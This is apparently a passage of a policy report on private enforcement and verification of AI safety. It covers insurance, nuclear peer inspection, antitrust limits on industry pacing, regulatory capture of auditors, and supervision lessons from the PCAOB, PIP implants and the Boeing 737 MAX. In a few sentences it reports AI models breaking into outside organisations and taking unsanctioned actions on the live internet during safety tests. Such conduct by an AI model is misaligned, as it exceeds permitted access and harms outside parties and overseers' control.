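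Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. CSIS cites a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set superficial security requirements and often reimbursed ransom payments, which may have encouraged more attacks. CSIS argues that those insurers had no way to check their clients' security, and recommends licensed verifiers and a national database of AI incidents to help AI insurers do better. Insurers may therefore depend on verifiers rather than replace them.

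Insurance can also discourage honesty inside a company. David Sacks has suggested that an insurer might refuse to cover executives' personal liability because of a safety problem reported internally under the White House accord. That would give the accord some force, but it would also give executives a reason to keep such problems out of writing.

### A compulsory market with few insurers

If a law required several billion dollars of cover, insurers would probably have to pool their capital to provide it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, counts this pooling as an advantage, because competing insurers have little reason to fund research that would also help their rivals. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, so an insurer covering the whole street benefits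 more from the improvement than the owner does.

The same arrangement could let insurers collect large rents. In the earlier fee calculation, compulsory insurance raises L to the full amount a developer would lose by shutting down, and pooling capital removes competing insurers. Weil says the system is working if a developer has to change course because it can't afford the premium, but that is right only if the premium reflects the risk. If half of the premium is rent, the law will also stop some developers that were safe enough.

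Trout (2025) recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers only catastrophic risks. He would bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the developer that owns it. A captive puts no outsider's money at risk, so it adds no outside scrutiny. A mutual would have little reason to overcharge its members, since they would own any surplus. But its members would be the established developers, and they could set terms that a new competitor would struggle to meet. A law creating a mutual should therefore give newcomers a right to join at a premium based on their risk, and let them appeal to a public regulator.

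### Nuclear inspections after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators have run something close to this system for more than four decades. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, though no law required them to. About once every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. It also tells chief executives privately how their plants compare. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes in depth how safety standards changed afterward and treats the success of this self-regulation as surprising.

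Devanney, a writer on nuclear power and a harsh critic of public inspectors, credits the Price-Anderson Act. Under that law, if an accident costs more than the responsible plant's own insurance covers, every other plant must contribute. He calls it a "suicide pact". But in 1979 operators could have owed at most $5 million per reactor, and the claims from Three Mile Island never grew large enough for the others to pay. Operators probably had more to fear from the public, since a second accident anywhere might have closed all of their plants.

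INPO's link to insurance makes its recommendations harder to ignore. Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured, so membership is voluntary only in theory. The operators' mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. This gives INPO a monopoly on a service its members need, but they have little reason to fear high fees because they fund and govern it. The greater danger is that INPO will be too lenient, which the public can't easily check because INPO keeps its plant reports confidential.

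Peer pressure also had limits. INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner didn't make the necessary changes. In 1987 the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988. INPO's expertise mattered, but the owner gave way only after the NRC had shut the plant down, which INPO had no power to do.

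Critics thought the NRC was too weak for this role. POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that since 1984 the NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring operators to do anything. Two members of Congress also worried about the NRC's closeness to INPO and asked for the official review that GAO published as *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

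AI developers share some of the conditions that made INPO possible. There are few of them, and Trout expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt all of their reputations. But most American nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies that lost no customers by telling one another about their mistakes. An AI developer that showed its methods to inspectors from rival companies might lose its lead. CSIS adds that officials know where every reactor is, and a reactor accident happens in one place, whereas a fault in a popular AI model could hurt thousands of businesses at once. The United States also has no AI regulator with a power comparable to the NRC's power to shut down a plant.

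### The claim that a careful developer should lead

Some AI developers justify building dangerous technology by saying that someone worse would otherwise build it first. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason he gave, as quoted by Ortutay, was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cited AI's great benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

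People outside the companies share part of this worry. *Foom Liability*, an essay about making developers liable for the danger of runaway AI, estimates a 55% chance that such liability would delay risky training and give safety researchers one to five more years. Its author also thinks liability would make reckless developers more likely to design the most powerful systems, and is unsure whether the world would be safer overall.

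The argument can justify almost any speed and a good deal of carelessness. Suppose people believe that a reckless company would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it led. A company with a 9% chance can still present itself as the better leader. Each developer can make the same claim about the next one, and all of them will then race. Like the armed groups that took over from bandits, the careful company also benefits if people keep fearing the worse one.

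It is also hard to tell which developer is the careful one. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists 2026 incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,000 test runs and announced them itself, whereas Google disclosed its incidents after the Wall Street Journal asked. Anthropic's greater openness counts in its favour, but this small difference is weak support for a claim to lead an industry.

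Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. That is better evidence of restraint than a statement of intent, because a delay gives rivals time to catch up. The announcement came less than four weeks after METR's study of how much the company had sped up.

### Rules that developers already set for others

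Anthropic's Mythos model can find flaws in software far faster than any person. In April 2026 the company restricted it to vetted organisations through Project Glasswing, which gives software makers time to repair flaws before criminals have a similar tool. Anthropic judged the danger, decides who may use the model and can presumably withdraw access, so it both makes and enforces the rules for this model.

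Restricting access to the model also gives Anthropic power over organisations that need it to protect themselves. A bank that expects attackers to have an equally capable model within a year could lose a great deal by being left out, so it might accept a high price or unwelcome conditions. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that restricted access already leaves insurers unable to judge what the most powerful models can do. Publishing the criteria for access and allowing appeals to someone outside the company would limit the scope for abuse without giving the model to everybody.

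Contracts show developers' bargaining power over their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a business that paid $100,000 in that time and lost $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $100,000. Developers do promise to cover customers against some copyright claims. Still, CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few firms sell the best models. A developer could use the same power to impose safety conditions, or to stop customers from using a competitor.

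Developers also influence one another through technical standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight, because American courts decide negligence cases by asking what a reasonable company would have done. A developer that helps write a standard may therefore influence what its rivals must do to defend themselves in court. Companies can abuse their influence over standards, as in the Hydrolevel case, where a company's representatives used a standards body against a competitor.

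### Coordinated pacing and competition law

Amodei wants rules that slow the whole industry and says voluntary action won't be enough. ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that he wants companies to be required to assess the risks before training a new model, and authorities to be able to block releases that pose unacceptable risks. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day wait. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his earlier call for a slower pace, while critics asked whether tighter rules would restrict competition and let established companies control the industry's standards.

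Safety rules can narrow or widen the leading company's advantage, depending on their details. A compulsory wait would mostly slow the company with the most capable model, so it should help rivals catch up. Expensive safety requirements make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. A programme costing $500 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but half the revenue of a company earning $1 billion.

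The level of a capability limit also affects competition. Suppose the leading developers already sell models that score 100 on some measure of dangerous ability, and a smaller rival's best model scores 80. If extra safeguards are required only above 120, the rival can still catch up without them. If the limit is 90 and models already on sale are exempt, the rival can't match the leaders' products without adding safeguards that the leaders never had to add. A fairer rule would require the same safeguards for models already on sale.

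In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer can delay its own model, as Anthropic did. But if several developers agree on release dates or training limits, they have agreed to compete less, and a concern for safety may not protect them. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court rejected this defence, holding that companies can't justify such a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

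European law is somewhat more flexible. It allows an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. But in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement among AI developers to do no more safety work than their rivals would look much the same.

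Developers can cooperate in ways that carry less antitrust risk. They can usually share warnings about security flaws and develop common tests, as long as they don't also exchange prices or product plans. One company can generally refuse to supply a customer it considers reckless, but a joint refusal by several companies may be an illegal boycott. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. If the law passes, companies can comply with it without any agreement among themselves. Federal officials can also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Such an agreement must serve national defence, and officials must supervise it.

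Amodei's request for legislation therefore avoids most of the legal risk of a private pact. It also leaves elected officials to set the limits, though with advice from the companies they will affect.

### Whether anyone else knows enough to act

Developers can reply, with some justification, that someone has to make these decisions and nobody else understands the technology well enough. No official could have restricted Mythos before Anthropic discovered what it could do, and waiting for a law might have given criminals access to it.

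But expertise doesn't entitle a company to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Hadfield and Freedman warn that self-regulation can reduce support for binding rules by making it look as though someone is already managing the risk. If that happens, governments have less reason to acquire the knowledge they lack, so the developers' argument from expertise holds for longer.

Governments know more about AI models than the argument implies. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests. The institute could discover this because it had access to the models and staff able to test them.

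A developer that finds a dangerous ability in one of its models could restrict the model at once and send its evidence to a public body. That body would have a fixed period, say 30 days, to confirm, change or lift the restriction. Competitors and excluded customers could take their objections to the public body instead of having to persuade the developer.

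## Keeping enforcers from shaping the rules in their own favour

A government that delegates enforcement because it lacks expertise will probably also ask its enforcers for advice on the rules. Their advice can be valuable, since they know which tests a model can cheat and which requirements companies satisfy only on paper. But their income depends on those rules, so an enforcer that can't raise its fee may try to earn more by changing the law.

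### What a verifier gains from a change in the rules

Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier audits three developers once a year. It charges each developer $3 million for an audit that costs the verifier $2 million, so it makes a profit of $3 million a year.

| Change in the rules | Yearly value to the verifier | Public-spirited reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers need two audits a year | $3 million | Models change within months |
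| Audits must also cover security, for an extra $1 million that costs the verifier $500,000 | $1.5 million | Thieves could steal a dangerous model |
| New verifiers need five years' experience, which keeps out a rival that would have forced the fee down to $2.2 million | $2.4 million | Beginners miss things |
| Nobody can sue a verifier for a careless audit, which had been costing it $500,000 a year in claims | $500,000 | Fear of lawsuits could drive verifiers out of a small market |

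If a lobbyist cost $300,000 and had a one-in-five chance of getting the experience requirement adopted, the expected gain in the first year alone would justify the hire.

Lawmakers disagree about how often developers need an audit. A bill the Illinois legislature passed in spring 2026 requires large developers to have one every year, while a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have them hire an IVO twice a year, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. Twice a year may well be right for a technology that changes so quickly, but it would also roughly double the number of audits verifiers could sell.

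Every change in the table has a respectable justification, so officials can't tell honest advice from self-interest from the request alone. They can learn more from results. If the second audit of the year regularly finds serious problems that arose after the first, the verifiers were right to ask for it. Asking experts who would not do the extra work also helps. An enforcer is more believable if it supports rules that cost it money, such as back-checks of its own reports, though it could be making a small concession to win a more valuable favour. A change of mind is suspicious if it follows a change in the enforcer's interests, as when a verifier favours easy entry until it gets its own licence.

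Private documents can be better evidence than any of this, but outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit.

### How insiders turned a boiler code against a competitor

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit, publishes more than 400 engineering codes. The codes are only advisory, but 46 states had adopted its boiler code by 1982, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* The boiler code required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode.

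McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Its competitor Hydrolevel sold one that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so without the delay Hydrolevel's sensor could have shut the boiler down when the overall level was safe. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, from McDonnell & Miller.

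John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned to ask ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the question to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it in, and an ASME employee passed it to Hardin, as was routine. Hardin could reply without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the answer as "unofficial". The employee signed Hardin's reply without checking it and mailed it on ASME stationery.

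The letter warned that with a delay there was "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above the danger point. This was wrong, because a manufacturer could place the sensor high enough to allow for the delay. But McDonnell & Miller's sales staff soon told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME replied that the code did not forbid time delays, but it added a warning that James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, had suggested. Customers remained wary. After the Wall Street Journal reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that its officials had acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped to write the question. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued, but before the trial it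 had to sell everything, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. The trial court ordered ASME to pay more than $7 million, but an appeals court found the amount excessive and sent it back for recalculation. The Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three that ASME was liable. Five of the justices held that an organisation answers for what its officials do with its apparent authority, even if it didn't approve their conduct or gain from it. They reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would be safest knowing as little as possible. The dissenters replied that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and might stop answering them to protect itself.

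Hardin, one of the two insiders, worked for a private enforcer, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. His motive is unclear, although the conglomerate that controlled Hartford bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. McDonnell & Miller clearly acted in its own commercial interest. In 1973 one of its executives recommended keeping James because of his skill in "influencing the various code making bodies" to favour the company's products. The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it with helping the company win more than 70% of the market.

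James and Hardin did their damage without changing the wording of the code. AI standards are much vaguer than a paragraph about water levels, so whoever interprets them will have more freedom. If a standard required verifiers to test a model "under realistic conditions", an established verifier with embedded staff could persuade an interpreting panel that only tests inside the company count, which would shut out a competitor that tests models through secure enclaves.

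The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) argues that people with conflicting interests can still write good standards if the committee is balanced and members disclose their interests and act in good faith. Disclosing employers would not have stopped James, because he concealed his part in writing the question. ASME later began publishing all written technical questions about its codes with its answers, and the extra scrutiny led it to correct a few of the answers. An AI standards body could do the same and also name whoever drafted each question and answer.

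### What counts as state supervision

North Carolina's state dental board had more power than ASME because it was a public agency. Practising dentists had to hold six of its eight seats. When dentists complained that other businesses were whitening teeth for less, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering providers and manufacturers to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. The state's dental law did not mention whitening, but the non-dentists left the market.

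A state can usually restrict competition without breaking federal antitrust law. In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the state's dental board claimed the same immunity, but six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected its claim. They held that a board controlled by people who work in the trade it regulates is immune only if it is carrying out a clear state policy under active state supervision. The supervisor can't work in the trade, and must review the substance of each decision that restricts competition and have the power to veto or change it. The supervisor must also actually make a decision, because the possibility of supervision isn't enough.

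The justices worried that even honest people who work in a market may confuse their own interests with the state's goals, and they did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. North Carolina objected that the ruling would discourage professionals from serving on such boards. The Court answered that a state can pay for members' legal defence, or preserve the board's immunity by supervising it.

SB 813 gives verifiers less control than the dentists had, because a state agency sets the criteria for IVOs. The ruling would become relevant if the agency ran short of experts and let a panel of existing IVOs decide on new applicants. An official who signed whatever the panel recommended would not be providing the supervision the Court required.

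Antitrust law does not help against a rule that is merely excessive. If developers had to buy two audits a year when one was enough, they would have little basis for an antitrust claim as long as any qualified verifier could compete for the work.

### Do private prisons lead to longer sentences?

Critics of private enforcement often point to American prison companies, which earn more when they hold more prisoners. The Corrections Corporation of America warned in its 2014 annual report that more lenient sentencing could reduce demand for its services, as VoxEU notes. In Pennsylvania's "kids for cash" scandal, two judges took bribes from private detention facilities to give young offenders harsher sentences.

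Economists disagree about whether this reflects a general pattern. At Washington State University, Gregmar Galinato and Ryne Rohla found that private prisons led to 178 more prisoners per million people each year, and to longer sentences for crimes such as fraud, where judges have more discretion (described in the university's *Privatized prisons lead to more inmates, longer sentences, study finds*, 2020). The two possible explanations were corruption and the space that private prisons create, since judges hesitate to send people to full prisons.

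Dippel and Poyker (2023), in *Do Private Prisons Affect Criminal Sentencing?*, found that private prisons had only a small effect on sentences, and they doubt that prison companies influence judges directly. They compared courts on either side of a state border, because such courts serve similar areas but send people to different states' prisons. They also tracked sentences month by month around the opening of each prison. In a 2020 draft that used 13 states for the border comparison, they estimated that a typical new private prison lengthened sentences by about 1%, or 14 days. In a 2019 draft, they had estimated that doubling a state's private prison capacity lengthened sentences by 1.3%. New public prisons had no such effect.

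The timing of the longer sentences is odd if corruption caused them. According to the 2020 draft, sentences were more than three months longer during the first two months after a private prison opened, then returned to normal. The prison took roughly those two months to fill. The effect was also no larger before elections, when judges tend to become harsher and a campaign contribution from a prison company should be most useful to them.

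The draft suggested that judges were responding to cost. Many states guarantee to pay for 75% to 90% of a private prison's beds, so an extra prisoner costs the state almost nothing until the prison reaches that level. The published version gives more weight to a simpler explanation, that a new prison is briefly on judges' minds. The draft also criticised an earlier version of Galinato and Rohla's study for lacking data on defendants' criminal records and the severity of their crimes, and for using federal cases, since federal courts don't necessarily send people to nearby prisons.

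Dippel and Poyker's study is the more convincing of the two, but it measures judges' sentences, so it is a weaker test of whether companies persuade legislatures to pass harsher laws. The 2019 draft did find that changes in state law did not explain the longer sentences. Prison companies may still have won favours that these data don't capture. The research does show that a financial interest in harsh rules is poor evidence that anyone has bought them.

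It also suggests that enforcement can increase without lobbying. If a state paid a verifier a flat yearly fee that covered up to ten audits, officials might order all ten because the extra ones looked free.

### How companies influence AI policy

Research on influence over AI policy has focused on the companies that build and sell AI. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The middle column below gives the number of interviews in which experts identified each channel of influence. The right-hand column adds ways a verifier might use the same channel.

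| Channel | Interviews | How a verifier might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Promote its own tests as the normal way to measure danger |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Meet legislators and testify at hearings |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Fund research or offer scarce data |
| Control of information | 9 | Choose which findings officials hear about |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 | Rely on officials' respect for technical experts |
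| Influence over the media | 7 | Brief journalists on alarming results |

These counts show which channels experts think are important, not how much each one changed policy. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors, and one of the three thought this wasn't yet a goal because developers had not found a way to make money from AI, a reason that is now out of date.

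In a newer study, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looked for 27 patterns of "corporate capture" in 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reports 249 cases. The Lab chose events that were likely to attract heavy lobbying, so the total is weak evidence about ordinary policymaking. An article's description of pressure also doesn't establish that the pressure worked.

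Verifiers would have some advantages over developers in using these channels. An official who discounts a developer's opinion of its own model may trust an evaluator with no shares in the company. If the evaluator then cites secret evidence to call for closer inspection, few people will be able to dispute it.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI safety. The theory is named after two groups that gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers quietly profited from the loss of legal competition. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. A nonprofit verifier could be both, because it might sincerely fear advanced AI and also need the work, and even if it was sincere, a rule it supported could still be a bad one.

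### Who backed California's auditor laws

The Assembly committee recorded the supporters and opponents of SB 813 as of 1 July 2026, before the legislature settled the final text. Besides Fathom, the bill's sponsor, the supporters included the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation; privacy and children's groups; four academics; and Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems and might gain customers from the bill. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill because it would add to a patchwork of state rules. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it.

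Anthropic, OpenAI and the Business Software Alliance, another trade association, are not on either list. Anthropic and OpenAI did publicly support the Illinois bill, which goes further than SB 813 by making audits compulsory. The bill covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would do little to keep small competitors out.

People outside the auditing profession sometimes want strict entry rules for auditors too. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups wrote that auditors should be certified professionals who face consequences for misconduct. Such requirements could keep out incompetent auditors, but they could also postpone audits for years if hardly anyone qualified. Some of the companies those groups represent might not object to the delay.

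Accountants have the clearest commercial interest visible in the committee's record. The June version of SB 813 reserved one of the proposed commission's seven seats for the head of the state board that regulates accountants, or that person's representative. The July amendments gave the seat to a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession". They also required the commission to consult accountants, auditors and others where appropriate, whereas the June version had only allowed it to. The committee attributed these and other changes to feedback from stakeholders but did not say who had asked for which change.

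The accountant's seat on the commission would have given a profession that hoped to sell audits a vote on the standards for them, which is a conflict of interest whoever proposed the seat. There was a good reason to include an accountant, since accountants have long experience of auditing, and one vote in seven would have been far short of the dentists' majority. The seat disappeared when the legislature dropped the commission.

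Four outside experts advised on the November report that recommended compulsory verification. Random Lengths News names them as former White House chief digital officer Jason Goldman, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford University and Gillian Hadfield. The report's plan resembles Hadfield's regulatory market.

Backing a law, or inventing the idea behind it, does not prove capture. Governments should consult people who have thought about a problem for years, and academics often hope that officials will use their work. Hadfield's role would be more troubling if she had a financial stake in a future verifier, or if the state had heard only from people who already favoured her model. The report departs from the most generous version of private governance by having the state write the standards itself. Fathom got a much weaker law than the one it first sponsored.

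### Which safeguards would help

Organisations that certify companies should not vote on the standards they apply. If ASME had followed that rule, Hardin could not have chaired the subcommittee, but James could still have joined it because he worked for a manufacturer. The rule should therefore also exclude developers from decisions about their competitors' models or verifiers. Both groups could still submit evidence in public and explain which tests had failed in practice. The drawback is that officials would have to understand that evidence well enough to reject some of it. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government partly for this reason.

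Disclosure of funding is easy and worth requiring, but it only helps officials know where to look. It would be more useful to also require any verifier that proposes a rule to estimate the rule's effect on its own income. In the example above, the verifier would have had to state that a second audit was worth $3 million a year to it. Legislators could then adopt the rule for two years and renew it only if the extra audits had found enough to justify their cost.

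Limits on lobbying are harder to defend. The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, so a state that banned licensed verifiers from lobbying would probably face a lawsuit. A ban would also silence the people most likely to notice a faulty test. California could instead bar verifiers from spending fees from compulsory audits on lobbying, but this would only restrain verifiers with no other income. A verifier with donors could lobby with donations and pay its staff from audit fees. To address direct advocacy, Wei and colleagues suggest more transparency and stronger civil society groups.

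An official who writes the criteria for IVOs might be lenient towards a verifier that could later offer them a job. A cooling-off period before the official could take such a job would reduce that temptation. But verifiers and AI developers are the main other employers of these specialists, so a long ban could discourage them from working for the state at all. A one-year ban on joining any organisation the official had helped to license would deter fewer of them. Better salaries for regulators, which Wei and colleagues also recommend, would give officials less reason to leave.

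Seats for the public help only if their holders can follow the argument. The June version of the California commission had one member for civil society and one for workers, alongside two from businesses that develop or use AI. The Chamber of Commerce complained that no seven people could understand every use of AI. This is a fair point, especially for members without a company's technical staff behind them, so public members would need a budget to hire experts. It also matters who appoints the members. Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the governor would appoint nearly the whole commission, and the bill's author agreed to let the leaders of each house of the legislature choose one member.

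Open licensing, which grants a licence to any organisation that meets published criteria, gives verifiers less to gain from lobbying. If the rival in the example had already entered and pushed the fee down to $2.2 million, a second yearly audit would have been worth $600,000 to the original verifier instead of $3 million. Licensing would stay open only if existing verifiers had no say over individual applications, and if rejected applicants received written reasons and could appeal. Open licensing would not stop verifiers from being lenient where developers choose their own verifiers.

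## Supervising, testing and replacing the enforcers

A verifier with a licence, a steady fee and no vote on the rules can still do poor work or abuse its position. A supervisor has to inspect it, repeat some of its tests, watch for signs of capture, punish it when necessary and replace it if punishment fails. Supervisors in accounting, medicine, aviation and horseracing have tried to do parts of this job, with mixed results.

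### Inspecting auditors after Enron

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another's work. Then Enron and WorldCom collapsed after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved both companies' false accounts. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its board and approves its budget. Its money comes mostly from a compulsory levy on listed companies, so an audit firm can't punish it by withholding payment.

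The PCAOB annually inspects each firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors pick particular audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. They publish the faults they find in individual audits but keep criticism of a firm's quality controls confidential for a year, and permanently if the firm fixes the problem in that time. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but investors may spend the year relying on a weak auditor without knowing it.

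The inspections seem to have improved audits. China and several other countries refused for years to let American inspectors visit their auditors, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that were open to inspection with those that were not. He found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

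Part of the improvement came from weak firms leaving the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left after the 2002 reforms, and that these firms had generally been worse than those that stayed. Their exit did little harm because many other audit firms remained, but a state with only three AI verifiers might be unable to do without even a bad one.

The PCAOB's published results are harder to interpret than these comparisons. Its staff found that the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. But inspectors look for risky audits, so the percentages don't describe a typical audit, and the fall may only mean that inspectors chose different audits.

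KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired a former PCAOB employee and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. Some of its staff then improved the paperwork for those audits. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle the resulting case, which also covered cheating on training exams. An AI supervisor whose staff leave to work for verifiers would be vulnerable to the same kind of leak. It could wait until the verifier has closed its files and then choose at random which audits to review, so that nobody has a list to leak beforehand.

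### Breast implants and announced visits

A supervisor can tell from a verifier's files whether the verifier followed its procedures, but not whether its verdict was right. The Gujarat back-checks checked whether verdicts were right by measuring the same chimneys again. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, did no comparable test when it checked the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

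PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and about 300,000 women in 65 countries received its products. TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed the company to sell implants throughout the European Union. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not test the implants or read PIP's business records. A patient later argued that the records would have shown how little approved gel PIP was buying. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

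The patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that the law did not generally oblige a certifier to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. A certifier had to take whatever steps were necessary only if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. The court left compensation to national law, and Schmitt lost her case. French courts contradicted one another for years before a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company has maintained that PIP deceived it.

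Under the European ruling, a certifier must investigate only when it has evidence of a problem, so it can avoid the duty by not looking for evidence. The American justices in the Hydrolevel case had a similar worry about rewarding ignorance. A law on AI verifiers could prevent this by listing a few checks that they must always make. For instance, it might require them to test the model customers are using, rather than a copy the developer has prepared, on a day the developer doesn't choose.

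The EU later responded to PIP, reasonably, by supervising certifiers more strictly. It required them to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years, and it made it much harder to qualify as a certifier. When the new rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 certifiers had qualified, fewer than before, and the resulting queue was so long that the EU gave many manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates.

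### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to low speeds. The FAA had delegated much of the assessment of MCAS to Boeing, and key FAA officials did not fully understand how much more powerful the system had become. An official who approves a system early and then delegates the details may never learn that the system has changed. AI models change far more often than aircraft, so a verifier should specify exactly which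 version it is approving and which changes would require a new approval.

Before either crash, a 2016 survey inside Boeing found that 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA perceived undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. Money was one source of pressure, since Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. An anonymous survey is cheap, and a supervisor can learn from it without waiting for an accident. The state could survey the staff of AI verifiers every year, and it should keep the answers from their managers.

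Boeing's case is more extreme than a licensed verifier's because the company was checking its own product. But a verifier that relies on a developer's own analysis could end up in nearly the same position.

In 2019 the FAA withdrew Boeing's delegated authority to issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX planes, and it issued them itself for nearly six years. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume the task on alternate weeks. An arrangement like this lets the supervisor keep comparing its own inspections with the company's. If its inspectors find many more faults than the company does, it can take the other weeks back too.

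### Warning signs

Signs of trouble usually have an innocent explanation as well, so a supervisor should treat them as reasons to look closer.

| Sign | Which capture it suggests | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verifier fails almost nobody | Of the enforcer | Its clients are careful | Repeat some of its tests, and give it a model with known faults |
| Clients switch verifiers after bad reports | Of the enforcer | The old verifier was slow or expensive | See whether the new verifier followed up the old one's findings |
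| Fees rise faster than costs | By the enforcer | Cheap contracts had been losing money | Compare accounts, hours worked and rivals' fees |
| Only one verifier can apply a new rule | By the enforcer | It invented the best test | Find out who drafted the rule, and whether others can license the test |
| Findings appear or disappear during negotiations | Either | The company corrected a factual error | Compare dated drafts with the correspondence |

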